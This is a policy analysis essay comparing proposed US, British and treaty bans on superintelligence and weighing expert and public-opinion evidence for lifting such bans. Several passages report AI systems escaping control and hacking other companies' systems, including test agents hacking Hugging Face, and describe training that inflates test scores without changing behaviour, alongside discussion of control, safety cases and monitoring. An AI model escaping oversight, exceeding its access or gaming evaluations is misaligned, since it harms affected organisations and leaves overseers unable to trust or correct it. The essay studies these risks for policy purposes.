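Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, introduced in 2022, would have to be in a declared facility where inspectors could check how the chips were used. In practice, an H100 might perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, so 16 of them would take roughly 18 days to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, and almost five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore evade monitoring but would need years to train a forbidden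 model.

The limit on training compute would weaken as algorithms improve. At the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold in about two years and one month. Two years after the treaty came into force, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could be nearly as good as one trained with 10²⁵ at the start.

The draft treaty would also restrict research. Members would ban work that advances towards superintelligence, such as developing more efficient training algorithms, and work that makes the treaty harder to verify, such as developing methods for training a model across many scattered computers. This is the most intrusive part of the proposal, because researchers could break the law just by working out ideas on paper. It is also hard to leave out, because the limit on training would have to keep falling as algorithms became more efficient.

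Companies and individuals would face whatever penalties their own governments chose. Treaty members could also act against any country trying to build superintelligence, even one that had not joined, and could use sabotage or force as a last resort.

Scher and colleagues intend the halt to last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk. This is fairly close to the 2025 statement's first condition, and it makes the treaty more like a conditional prohibition than either bill is. But governments would decide when the risk had passed, and they would not need broad agreement among scientists. The public would have no say beyond whatever influence people have over their own governments.

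Larkspur's planned run would be 500 times the treaty's limit, so the company would have to abandon it. Finishing the run in 100 days would take about 145,000 H100s, which Larkspur would have to declare even if it used them only to serve customers. It could probably keep selling access to its current model, because the drafters want people to keep today's safe applications. It could not use that model to look for better training methods, even if a person approved every experiment. It could train new models using up to 10²⁴ operations if it reported them and accepted monitoring.

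| | US bill | British bill | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main forbidden acts | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a banned system | Developing or operating superintelligence; automating AI research | Training above the limit; research that advances towards superintelligence |
| Precursors | Any one of six traits | Four skills, automated AI research and computing capacity | Training compute, AI chips and research |
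| Numerical limits | 10²⁵ operations, for the pause | None | 10²⁴ operations, or 10²³ in post-training; 16 H100s outside declared facilities |
| Supervisor | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The Home Secretary | An international technical body |
| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison | Up to life in prison; fines of 10 per cent of turnover or more; destruction of models and equipment | National penalties; action against countries that build superintelligence |
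| What ends the ban | Repeal | Repeal | A judgement by governments that development is safe |
| Larkspur's training run | Must wait for the department's rules and a charter | Legal in principle, but risky | Forbidden |
| Larkspur's research agent | Must lose the banned traits or go | Needs human approval at each important stage | Must stop looking for better training methods |

### Reason's objections to the US bill

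In November 2026 Reason, a libertarian magazine, published a detailed criticism of the Sanders–Casar bill, complaining in part that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the bill and that the sponsors never define it. This matters less because the trait of automating or greatly accelerating AI research largely serves the purpose of a definition. That same month the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), a guide from the British government's AI testing body, used "recursive self-improvement" to mean the full automation of AI research, with no need for people to intervene. The bill's trait is broader, since a system could greatly accelerate research long before it reached full automation.

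The trait is also loosely defined, because the text that Reason quotes gives no figure for "greatly". This matters because METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic is 1.3 to 3 times. Most people would call a threefold speed-up great, but many would not say that of a 30 per cent increase.

Reason argues that the word "automate" avoids this difficulty, because a system that automates research has the trait no matter how much time it saves. But "automate" is also ambiguous. If a system must automate the whole process, current models don't qualify, because people still set the priorities and judge the results. If automating any part is enough, the trait may cover ordinary programming assistants.

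Actual use falls between these extremes. In August 2026, AI systems were completing 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier, according to Anthropic figures cited in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) by GovAI, an AI policy research centre. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether that amounts to automating the process. ControlAI's test, which depends on whether a person approved each stage, is easier to apply despite its weakness.

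The missing definition would matter more in a shorter bill devoted to recursive self-improvement, because that bill would have to define the term. Casar suggested such a "skinny bill" in an interview released on 11 November. It would stop recursive self-improvement from continuing unchecked until people had better control of the situation. Because it would conditionally prohibit a precursor to superintelligence, it would be closer in form to the 2025 statement than the bill he had introduced. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill.

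Reason's strongest point is that a single trait makes a system illegal and that, by the sponsors' own account, current models already have some of the listed traits. When they introduced the bill, Sanders and Casar said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the list. Reason quotes the bill itself, and Roll Call also reports that systems with these traits would be banned, although Stan says the sponsors' summary describes a system's ability to change its own functions as only a warning sign, which might suggest a milder rule. On Reason's reading, the bill would outlaw today's leading models, and the permanent ban would still do so after the pause ended.

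The sponsors do not appear to have answered Reason directly, but they would probably accept much of this. They argue that the bill is needed because AI systems are already dangerous. In the announcement of 3 September, they said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. They also noted that the three companies had promised to stop or delay development if their systems became too dangerous for the available safeguards. Sanders and Casar presented the bill as a way to hold the companies to those promises. Casar has since said that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk.

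This is a reasonable defence of strict regulation, but it does not fully answer the objection. The companies promised to stop until they had adequate safeguards, whereas the bill would forbid a system with one of the traits however good its safeguards were. Casar has told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he praised the technology's potential for medicine. The bill would not pause a narrow system that helps to design drugs, but people who hear him may not realise that they could lose the general-purpose assistant they use every day.

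Reason also objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Governments already restrict dangerous things this way. For example, people may not keep smallpox virus at home, even if it has never infected anyone. This approach is harder to apply to AI because scientists know what smallpox does but disagree about which abilities lead to superintelligence. "Could lead to" is a very low standard of proof for an offense punishable by 20 years in prison.

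Finally, Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means a person knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead anyway. Suppose Larkspur's safety team warned that a training run would probably produce a model that deceives people, and the executives approved it because a competitor was ahead. A law limited to intentional violations would probably not reach them, because they did not want a deceptive model. Dangerous traits often emerge from training without anyone intending them, so a ban on deliberate acts alone would miss many of the cases its sponsors fear most.

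The sponsors are therefore right to include recklessness, but developers need to know which risks the law covers. A list of required tests would help, because executives who did everything required would have a good defence and those who skipped a test or ignored its result would have little excuse. ControlAI's proposal partly does this by normally treating a failure to follow the prescribed precautions as evidence of recklessness.

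In other respects, Reason's objection applies more strongly to the British draft. ControlAI's definition of recklessness covers people who "failed to give due consideration" to a substantial risk when a reasonable person would have considered it. They need not have known about the risk, which makes the standard closer to negligence. An engineer could face a life sentence for overlooking a danger he should have noticed.

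## Broad scientific consensus as the first condition for lifting the ban

The first condition in the 2025 statement, "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", does not specify which scientists must agree, how many, or who decides whether they do. What they would be agreeing on is also less clear than it looks.

### What scientists would have to agree on

"Will be done" is a higher standard than "can be done". Scientists might accept that a patient developer could build a controllable superintelligence but doubt that companies racing one another would be patient enough, and those doubts would keep the ban in place. Scientists would therefore have to judge a developer's security, incentives and management as well as its engineering, and much of that lies outside computer science.

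The word "it" is also ambiguous. If lifting the ban freed every company to build superintelligence, scientists would need confidence in even the least careful company. If an authority lifted the ban for one system at a time, scientists would only have to judge that system, and the ban would work like a licensing scheme with a very demanding test. The second reading is probably the only workable one, because nobody can assess a system whose design is still unknown.

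A system could also meet only one of the two requirements, safety and controllability. In *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre argues that no superintelligence would be controllable. He defines meaningful control as people's ability to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He thinks people would lose a contest with a system that is faster and better at strategy than they are. Even without a contest, he argues, they could not follow its work closely enough to direct it, and competition would push companies and governments to hand it more and more decisions.

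The point about speed is the most persuasive, because it holds even if the system has good goals. If a system works fifty times as fast as a person, a manager who takes one day off returns to seven weeks of decisions. But people do sometimes control what they cannot follow. For example, shareholders can dismiss the board of a company whose business they barely understand, although they rely on courts and auditors who are about as capable as the board. Scientists would have to settle many questions about safety, and much of that work would be determining whether people could find auditors as capable as a superintelligence.

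Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, expects superintelligence to be controllable. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses the one that minimizes a cost function. The designers fix part of that function, and the system cannot change it. He has since argued that engineers could write safety rules into the fixed part and refine them over time, as they did with jet engines. The hard part is writing rules that a very capable planner cannot satisfy disastrously. LeCun also thinks that today's language models are not controllable in this sense. His optimism concerns a design that the leading companies do not use, so he could believe that superintelligence can be safe without saying that it will be.

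### What recent surveys found

Surveys are the most direct way to measure agreement. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests. In a round from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of all people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, the median expert puts the chance at 1 per cent by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100. If progress is slow, the median expert's estimates for the same years are 0.08, 1 and 2 per cent.

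The figures for the rapid scenario are the relevant ones for the ban, because in that scenario AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, which comes close to superintelligence. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant.

The answers depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. The same panel's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also uses a fairly low bar, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts can revise their answers to the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. With practical precautions, the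 number fell to five, including dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. The comparison is useful because the condition concerns superintelligence built with precautions, while most surveys cover only the present course.

Experts appear less alarmed when surveys ask other questions. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Existential threats did not feature prominently in their answers. But a researcher can worry most about fraud and still think there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 57.5 per cent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Someone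 who expects large benefits and a small chance of disaster could reasonably give that answer, but the scientific consensus condition depends only on the risk of disaster.

Some surveys cover policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61 per cent of the national security specialists surveyed thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would accept for continuing to push for American leadership. This question is more useful than most because it compares the risk people see with the risk they would accept.

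All these opinions can quickly go out of date. The national security survey closed before the summer's incidents in which companies lost control of their models. In spring 2026, the forecasting panel's median expert expected AGI around 2050, if it came this century at all. The AI Futures Project now expects AI that outdoes the best human researchers in 2027, and the panel may also think differently after the autumn's advances.

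Older surveys show how much wording and sampling matter. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes large surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, was among the roughly 20,000 people invited. He told Scientific American that he had declined because many questions took existential risk for granted (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). If many sceptics did the same, the survey overstated concern among researchers.

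### How far experts are from a consensus on safety

Suppose a law lifted the ban when 80 per cent of experts put the risk of catastrophe below 1 per cent. In the rapid scenario, the median expert puts the risk by 2100 at 10 per cent, so at most half of the panel could put it below 1 per cent, and the true share is probably much smaller.

Estimating the share of experts who put the risk below the 1 per cent limit requires an assumption about how widely their estimates vary. If the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two-thirds within a factor of ten of the median in either direction, then about 16 per cent of experts give less than a tenth of the median. With a median of 10 per cent, those experts put the risk below 1 per cent.

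| Group | Catastrophe | Median | Estimated share below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% | 16% |
| Same panel, rapid progress | The same, by 2050 | 5% | 24% |
| Same panel, rapid progress | The same, by 2030 | 1% | 50% |
| Same panel, slow progress | The same, by 2030 | 0.08% | 86% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 24% |
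| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 66% |
| Existential-risk specialists, February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% | None: the lowest answer was 5% |

Only the slow scenario for 2030 passes the test, and in that scenario nobody has built superintelligence. To pass in the rapid scenario for 2100, the median would have to fall roughly 70-fold, from 10 per cent to about 0.14 per cent. If experts disagreed less, so that two-thirds were within a factor of three of the median, a median of 0.4 per cent would be enough. Wide disagreement makes the condition harder to meet even if the typical expert is fairly relaxed. Experts do disagree widely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to differences between experts and the other half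 to each expert's own uncertainty.

The result depends heavily on which experts are asked. The superforecasters come from a 2022 forecasting tournament that Hadshar describes, in which specialists put the risk at 3 per cent, about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. The existential-risk specialists in the last row are 59 people who attended a meeting on the subject, and most people choose that career because they already think the danger is serious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports another survey, mainly of people starting careers in AI, in which three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes as bad as extinction. At most a quarter of them could have put the chance below 1 per cent.

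Excluding safety specialists would also bias the result. In one survey of AI experts, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, or they might not have learned the terms because they find the arguments weak.

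*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) suggests a historical reason for the split. Academic AI researchers became wary of predictions after the "AI winters", periods when earlier overpromising had given the field a bad name. They are still somewhat more cautious than safety specialists, but it is now very hard to find a concrete task that they would confidently say AI will be unable to do for long. Some therefore expect AI to surpass people at everything fairly soon, yet go on living as before.

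Asking AI systems would not get around the problem. The study *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the 2023 survey question to 241 models from 33 developers. The models learned from text that includes human estimates, so their answer is hardly independent evidence.

The worked example is unfair to developers in one respect, because the panel forecast the risk on the world's present course, while a regulator would ask about a particular system after years of safety work. Experts who now say 10 per cent might give that system a much lower figure. But the 1 per cent limit is generous to developers. A 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, and no regulator would approve a drug or a bridge that carried such a risk.

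### Assessment panels and academies

A survey counts experts' opinions without having them examine the evidence together. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, involves more joint review. It draws on more than 100 experts and on advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Its 2025 edition found that experts' assessments of loss of control ranged from implausible to likely. The report summarises research and makes no policy recommendations. Bengio also signed the 2025 statement, so opponents of the ban might not trust him if he said its condition was still unmet, although his agreement that it had been met would carry unusual weight.

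The United Nations has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 over American objections. This panel too may inform policy but not prescribe it. On 21 September, as Aguirre recounts, it warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" after OpenAI's test agents hacked Hugging Face during the summer. The warning came within about two months of OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests that an international panel can respond quickly when safety gets worse. To certify that superintelligence would be safe, the panel would need technical evidence that companies now keep secret. The United States, home to most of the leading companies, would also have to accept the verdict of a panel it voted against.

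National academies of science could be more acceptable to governments. The US National Academies, for example, screen committee members for conflicts of interest and send drafts to outside reviewers. Their studies often take more than a year, long enough for several generations of models to appear. A joint finding by the American, Chinese and European academies would be hard to dismiss as one country's view, but each academy would need access to foreign companies' models.

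Governments could also begin by finding out where scientists agree. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on the main risks and the best methods for dealing with each. It predicts that their answers would currently conflict, with no clear majority, but expects views to converge as the risks become more apparent. That seems plausible, though experts could just as well converge on the view that superintelligence is too dangerous to build. Scher and colleagues already see a broad consensus that misaligned AI poses a significant threat. Even if they are right, the condition requires scientists to agree that developers have dealt with the danger, not only that it is real.

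### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, such as "this system will not cause a catastrophe during a year of use by this company", and divides it into smaller claims until each is supported by tests or other evidence. Reviewers look for gaps in the argument and for facts that would defeat it. Scientists then have a specific argument to agree or disagree about, rather than a general question about AI.

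In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues describe four arguments a developer could make that an AI system is safe: it is incapable of causing a catastrophe, safeguards would stop it if it tried, it would not try, or trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. The argument from incapacity usually works for today's weaker models but would not work for superintelligence, which by definition outperforms everyone at hacking and strategy. Safeguards become harder to rely on for the same reason. A safety case for superintelligence would therefore rest largely on evidence about what the system would choose to do, or on the judgement of other AI systems, whose reliability somebody would have to establish first.

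Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that a safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the system. Engineers used to learn a great deal by writing one, but a company under time pressure can now use AI to write the documents and produce a coherent argument that none of its staff properly understands. They propose testing whether the decision-maker can explain the argument, reason with it, predict what the system will do, challenge the case and revise it. They tried the method on an imaginary company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working beside people, but have not yet tested real decision-makers.

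One finding from an analysis of the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was that being unable to understand a highly advanced AI "may itself be a useful thing to understand". For the ban, this would mean that reviewers who cannot follow the case for a superintelligence should treat their confusion as a reason to refuse it. They should be especially careful if an earlier AI system wrote the case for its successor, because thousands of scientists could agree with a persuasive document and still be wrong.

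### What the alignment research of 2026 adds

Evidence that a system would choose to behave well comes from alignment research, where the results of 2026 are mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that some training carries over to very different situations. They taught older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. It also helped to train models on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

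When the researchers instead trained a model on cases resembling the test, its test score improved but its results in separate audits did not. A developer making a safety case could therefore honestly report an excellent score that is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Reviewers would need audits that the developer had not seen and could not train for.

In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A few methods may still carry over well. But the most important situation to test is one in which a superintelligence could take control and nobody could stop it, and developers cannot safely create that situation. They have to infer how a superintelligence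 would behave there from weaker systems in milder circumstances, which is the kind of generalisation that Lindsey considers unreliable.

Scientists do not yet have a good basis for the required consensus. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that in September Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Mowshowitz reports that in November Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Still, Kutasov and colleagues' results are some evidence that research can solve the problem, and anyone who hopes to lift the ban should want much more work of this kind.

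### Whether "until proven safe" blocks the necessary research

Dean Ball's main objection to the condition is that the ban would outlaw the research needed to meet it. In the debate published by The Cognitive Revolution, he argued that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculating and have to build "at least big parts of it" and test them under constraint. In his view, a ban would either prevent this work or reserve it for a specially approved group, which would then have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world.

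Defenders of the statement have replied that other industries show safety before they build. Siméon Campos, who works on AI risk management, said so in the online exchange with Ball. Max Tegmark gave the example of nuclear reactors, where a company must calculate that a meltdown is likely less than once in 10,000 years before it gets permission to start construction. The comparison is weaker than it first seems, because engineers base that calculation on decades of data on pumps, valves and fuel from earlier reactors, and nobody has comparable data on superintelligence.

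A better comparison is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. They withdrew a control rod in small steps, and Fermi predicted the reading at each step before they took it. They could approach the critical point safely because they understood the physics well enough to know where it was and what would happen next. AI researchers could similarly test alignment methods on successively stronger systems, all short of superintelligence, and stop as soon as their predictions failed. The ban as worded would allow this. But researchers do not know at what point a system would become superintelligent, and abilities sometimes increase sharply from one model to the next, so a regulator would have to stop them well before that point.

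Mowshowitz replies that the realistic standard is acceptable risk, not proof, which fits the statement because it does not contain the word "proven". The reactor rule sets such a standard, with a limit of one meltdown per reactor in 10,000 years. If 400 reactors only just met that limit, the world could expect a meltdown about every 25 years. Society accepts some risk from reactors because people can still learn from a meltdown, however terrible. The acceptable risk of an accident that nobody survives would have to be far lower, and researchers would need correspondingly better evidence.

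Kokotajlo is probably right that the condition was included as a compromise, but that does not remove the practical difficulty. Ball is right that the last step, from the strongest permitted system to the first superintelligence, would always involve some untested behaviour. His objection applies less to research on the earlier steps, where most of the unsolved problems are. A law could address much of his objection by specifying which experiments researchers may run below the prohibited level and allowing more than one laboratory to run them under inspection.

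### Conflicts of interest and stubborn minorities

Many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them and often own shares in them, so they would gain from a finding that superintelligence is safe. Tegmark would leave the decision to independent experts who "don't have money on the line".

Yet some of the most alarming estimates come from inside the industry. In September 2026, after a colleague resigned over similar fears, Anthropic's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 per cent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). According to Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Hubinger meant within the next decade. Klainerman also cites about 50 per cent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind,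 and a reported 70 per cent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) see "a real risk" that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control the results.

When a company's researchers warn that its main project could be lethal, their warnings deserve more weight than their reassurances would, because they have more to lose than to gain by saying so. Some critics still suspect that such warnings serve to advertise how powerful the products are. A sensible rule would let company scientists present evidence and answer questions but not vote. Independent reviewers have interests too, and one whose reputation or funding depends on the danger may be slow to accept that it has passed.

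The opposite worry is that a minority could keep the ban in place forever. A reader of Mowshowitz's post on the 2025 statement asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met its two conditions. The answer depends on how much agreement counts as broad. Suppose a panel has 100 members and 80 must agree. If 15 members would never accept superintelligence whatever the evidence, lifting the ban would take 80 of the other 85, or 94 per cent. If 21 would never accept it, no evidence could lift the ban. A threshold of 60 would require 71 per cent of the 85, but the ban could then end while two in five experts still expected a catastrophe.

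Reasonable people can differ widely on the probability of doom. When asked for his in the debate, Ball said 0.01 per cent, though he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he does not take the concept seriously. The podcast's host, who signed the statement, could not see any argument that would bring him below 1 per cent. Under the 80 per cent rule, Ball would vote to lift the ban today, while the host might never do so.

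Safety cases offer a partial solution. A panel could require anyone who votes against a system to identify the claim they reject and the evidence that would change their mind. The developer could then try to supply that evidence. Barrett and colleagues treat even a reviewer's vague unease as a reason to search for a specific flaw. If the search finds one, a single dissenter may be right and the other 99 reviewers wrong. If repeated searches find nothing, the panel could reasonably give the unease less weight. A reviewer who opposes even safe superintelligence on principle has a political objection, which belongs under the condition of public support.

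## Public support as the second condition for lifting the ban

The second condition, "strong public buy-in", covers objections that would remain even if a system were shown to be safe. Suppose a developer built a system that harmed nobody and always obeyed its owners, but did every job better and more cheaply than people. Scientists could truthfully certify that it was safe and controllable, but many people might still not want it because they value their work or distrust the owners. Several fears in the 2025 statement's preamble, such as economic obsolescence, could come true even if a system worked exactly as intended.

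People would also be unable to opt out of an economy transformed by a superintelligence, whereas someone who dislikes mobile phones can mostly avoid owning one. A signatory writing for RUSI, a British defence think tank, restates the condition as "widespread public consent". That may be slightly weaker than buy-in, since people can consent to something without enthusiasm.

Public consent is collective, however, which weakens the argument from individual choice. A patient can refuse an operation whatever other people want, but if 70 per cent of voters approved superintelligence, the other 30 per cent would have to live with it too. Democracies impose many decisions on minorities, including decisions to go to war, and elected representatives usually make them. But if superintelligence's critics are right about control, the losing side could not reverse this decision at the next election, which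 is a good reason to require more than a bare majority. The word "strong" in the statement presumably means this, but the statement does not specify a percentage.

### Ways to measure consent

An opinion poll is the cheapest way to measure public support and the easiest to get wrong. Respondents answer in seconds, their answers have no consequences, and whoever writes the question can greatly influence the result. A legislature can hear evidence and attach conditions to lifting the ban, and it would have to vote anyway to repeal a statutory ban. But its members win or lose their seats mostly on other issues, and companies can lobby them.

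In 1978 Austria held a referendum on whether to start up its first nuclear power station, which was already finished. Just over 50 per cent voted no, and the station has never operated. A public can therefore refuse a technology even after it has been built, but a yes vote by the same margin, about one percentage point, would hardly have counted as strong support.

In a citizens' assembly, people chosen at random hear experts and campaigners from both sides and then vote. Ireland gathered 99 citizens in 2016 to consider its constitutional ban on abortion. They recommended changing it, and two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. An assembly followed by a referendum would also suit superintelligence, because the assembly would have time to learn about a difficult subject and the referendum would give everyone a say. If the assembly and the voters disagreed, it would be hard to call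 public support strong.

The statement doesn't specify which public it means. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, but Americans make up only about 4 per cent of the world's population. If 70 per cent of them voted to go ahead, about 3 per cent of humanity would have agreed. A worldwide majority vote would let a few very large countries outvote the rest. Giving each country one vote would give half the votes to countries with only a few per cent of the world's people between them.

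Switzerland handles a milder version of this problem by requiring constitutional amendments to win majorities of both voters and cantons. A worldwide version would need honest votes in countries that do not hold free elections. The nearest practical substitute is probably a treaty that many governments ratify, although some governments' consent is poor evidence of what their people want. Opinion differs between countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans.

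### The Future of Life Institute's survey

Three days before the statement appeared, the Future of Life Institute published the results of a survey it had commissioned. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs and communications firm, questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The firm reached them by text message and through a survey panel, weighted the sample to match the national population, and gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

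Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is very close to the 2025 statement's definition of superintelligence. The examples of superhuman AI included outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing even better AI. Respondents also read that Meta and OpenAI had said they intended to build such systems, and that many AI researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They were told that supporters expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks.

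Respondents then rated reasons for and against developing superhuman AI. About two-thirds called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop it, and a similar share called human extinction a good reason not to. Another 23 per cent called extinction a bad reason not to develop it. Some of them may have thought extinction too unlikely to matter, but others probably misread the scale, so the smaller differences in this survey deserve little weight.

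The main question was how each kind of AI should be developed. The table combines Bryson Gillette's figures with those in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The shares for normal business processes, for the remainder, and for waiting on superhuman AI come from subtracting the published figures.

| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
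|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Not until it is proven safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| An intermediate position, which Bryson Gillette calls "ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | 12% | 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |
| Remainder | 4% | 4% |

The institute got its headline figure of 64 per cent by adding the shares of respondents who gave the first two answers for superhuman AI, as its summary of the survey explains. But in the press release for the 2025 statement, Hardin describes all 64 per cent as wanting to wait for scientific agreement on safety. Mowshowitz similarly reports the figure as agreement with the statement.

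The 30 per cent of adults who answered "never" and the 34 per cent who would wait for proof of safety would presumably both support a ban today, but they might disagree about lifting it. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe, the "never" group would, by their own account, still oppose lifting the ban. If strong buy-in meant two-thirds of all adults, about 95 per cent of those outside that group would then have to agree. Those waiting for proof might change their minds, so scientific consensus could bring much of the public support needed. But one adult in five told Bryson Gillette that they trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

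In the press release, Max Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure covers everyone except the 5 per cent who chose "as quickly as possible", so it includes the 11 per cent who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes, as well as people with ambiguous views or none. Companies are racing in the ordinary course of business, which weakens the possible reply that people who want ordinary commercial development do not want a race. In his post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Tegmark himself uses "race to superintelligence safely" to describe people who want their own company or country to build it first. It would be fairer to say that 16 per cent wanted companies to carry on and 64 per cent did not.

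The survey also produced another figure of 64 per cent, for the share of respondents who supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, while 73 per cent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. Respondents rated each approach separately, and at least 37 per cent must have supported both, although one policy would stop development and the other would let it continue. Many people evidently wanted more caution but had not settled on what form it should take.

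### What other surveys found

Polling organisations with no stake in the ban have mostly asked about AI in general. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77 per cent of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23 per cent preferred speed. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports that eight in ten registered voters in a Fox News poll that December chose caution over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

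Americans' opinion of AI worsened further in 2026. Gallup found that attitudes had become more negative after two years of improvement, and that young adults had changed the most. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline*, 68 per cent of 1,320 respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute, found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and that people had little confidence in either party to manage it (Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026)).

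Public support for slowing or regulating AI does not amount to support for a ban. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In NatCen's 2024–25 survey, *How does public feel about artificial intelligence*, 72 per cent of adults in Britain supported laws to regulate AI, which is compatible with almost any policy except leaving companies unregulated.

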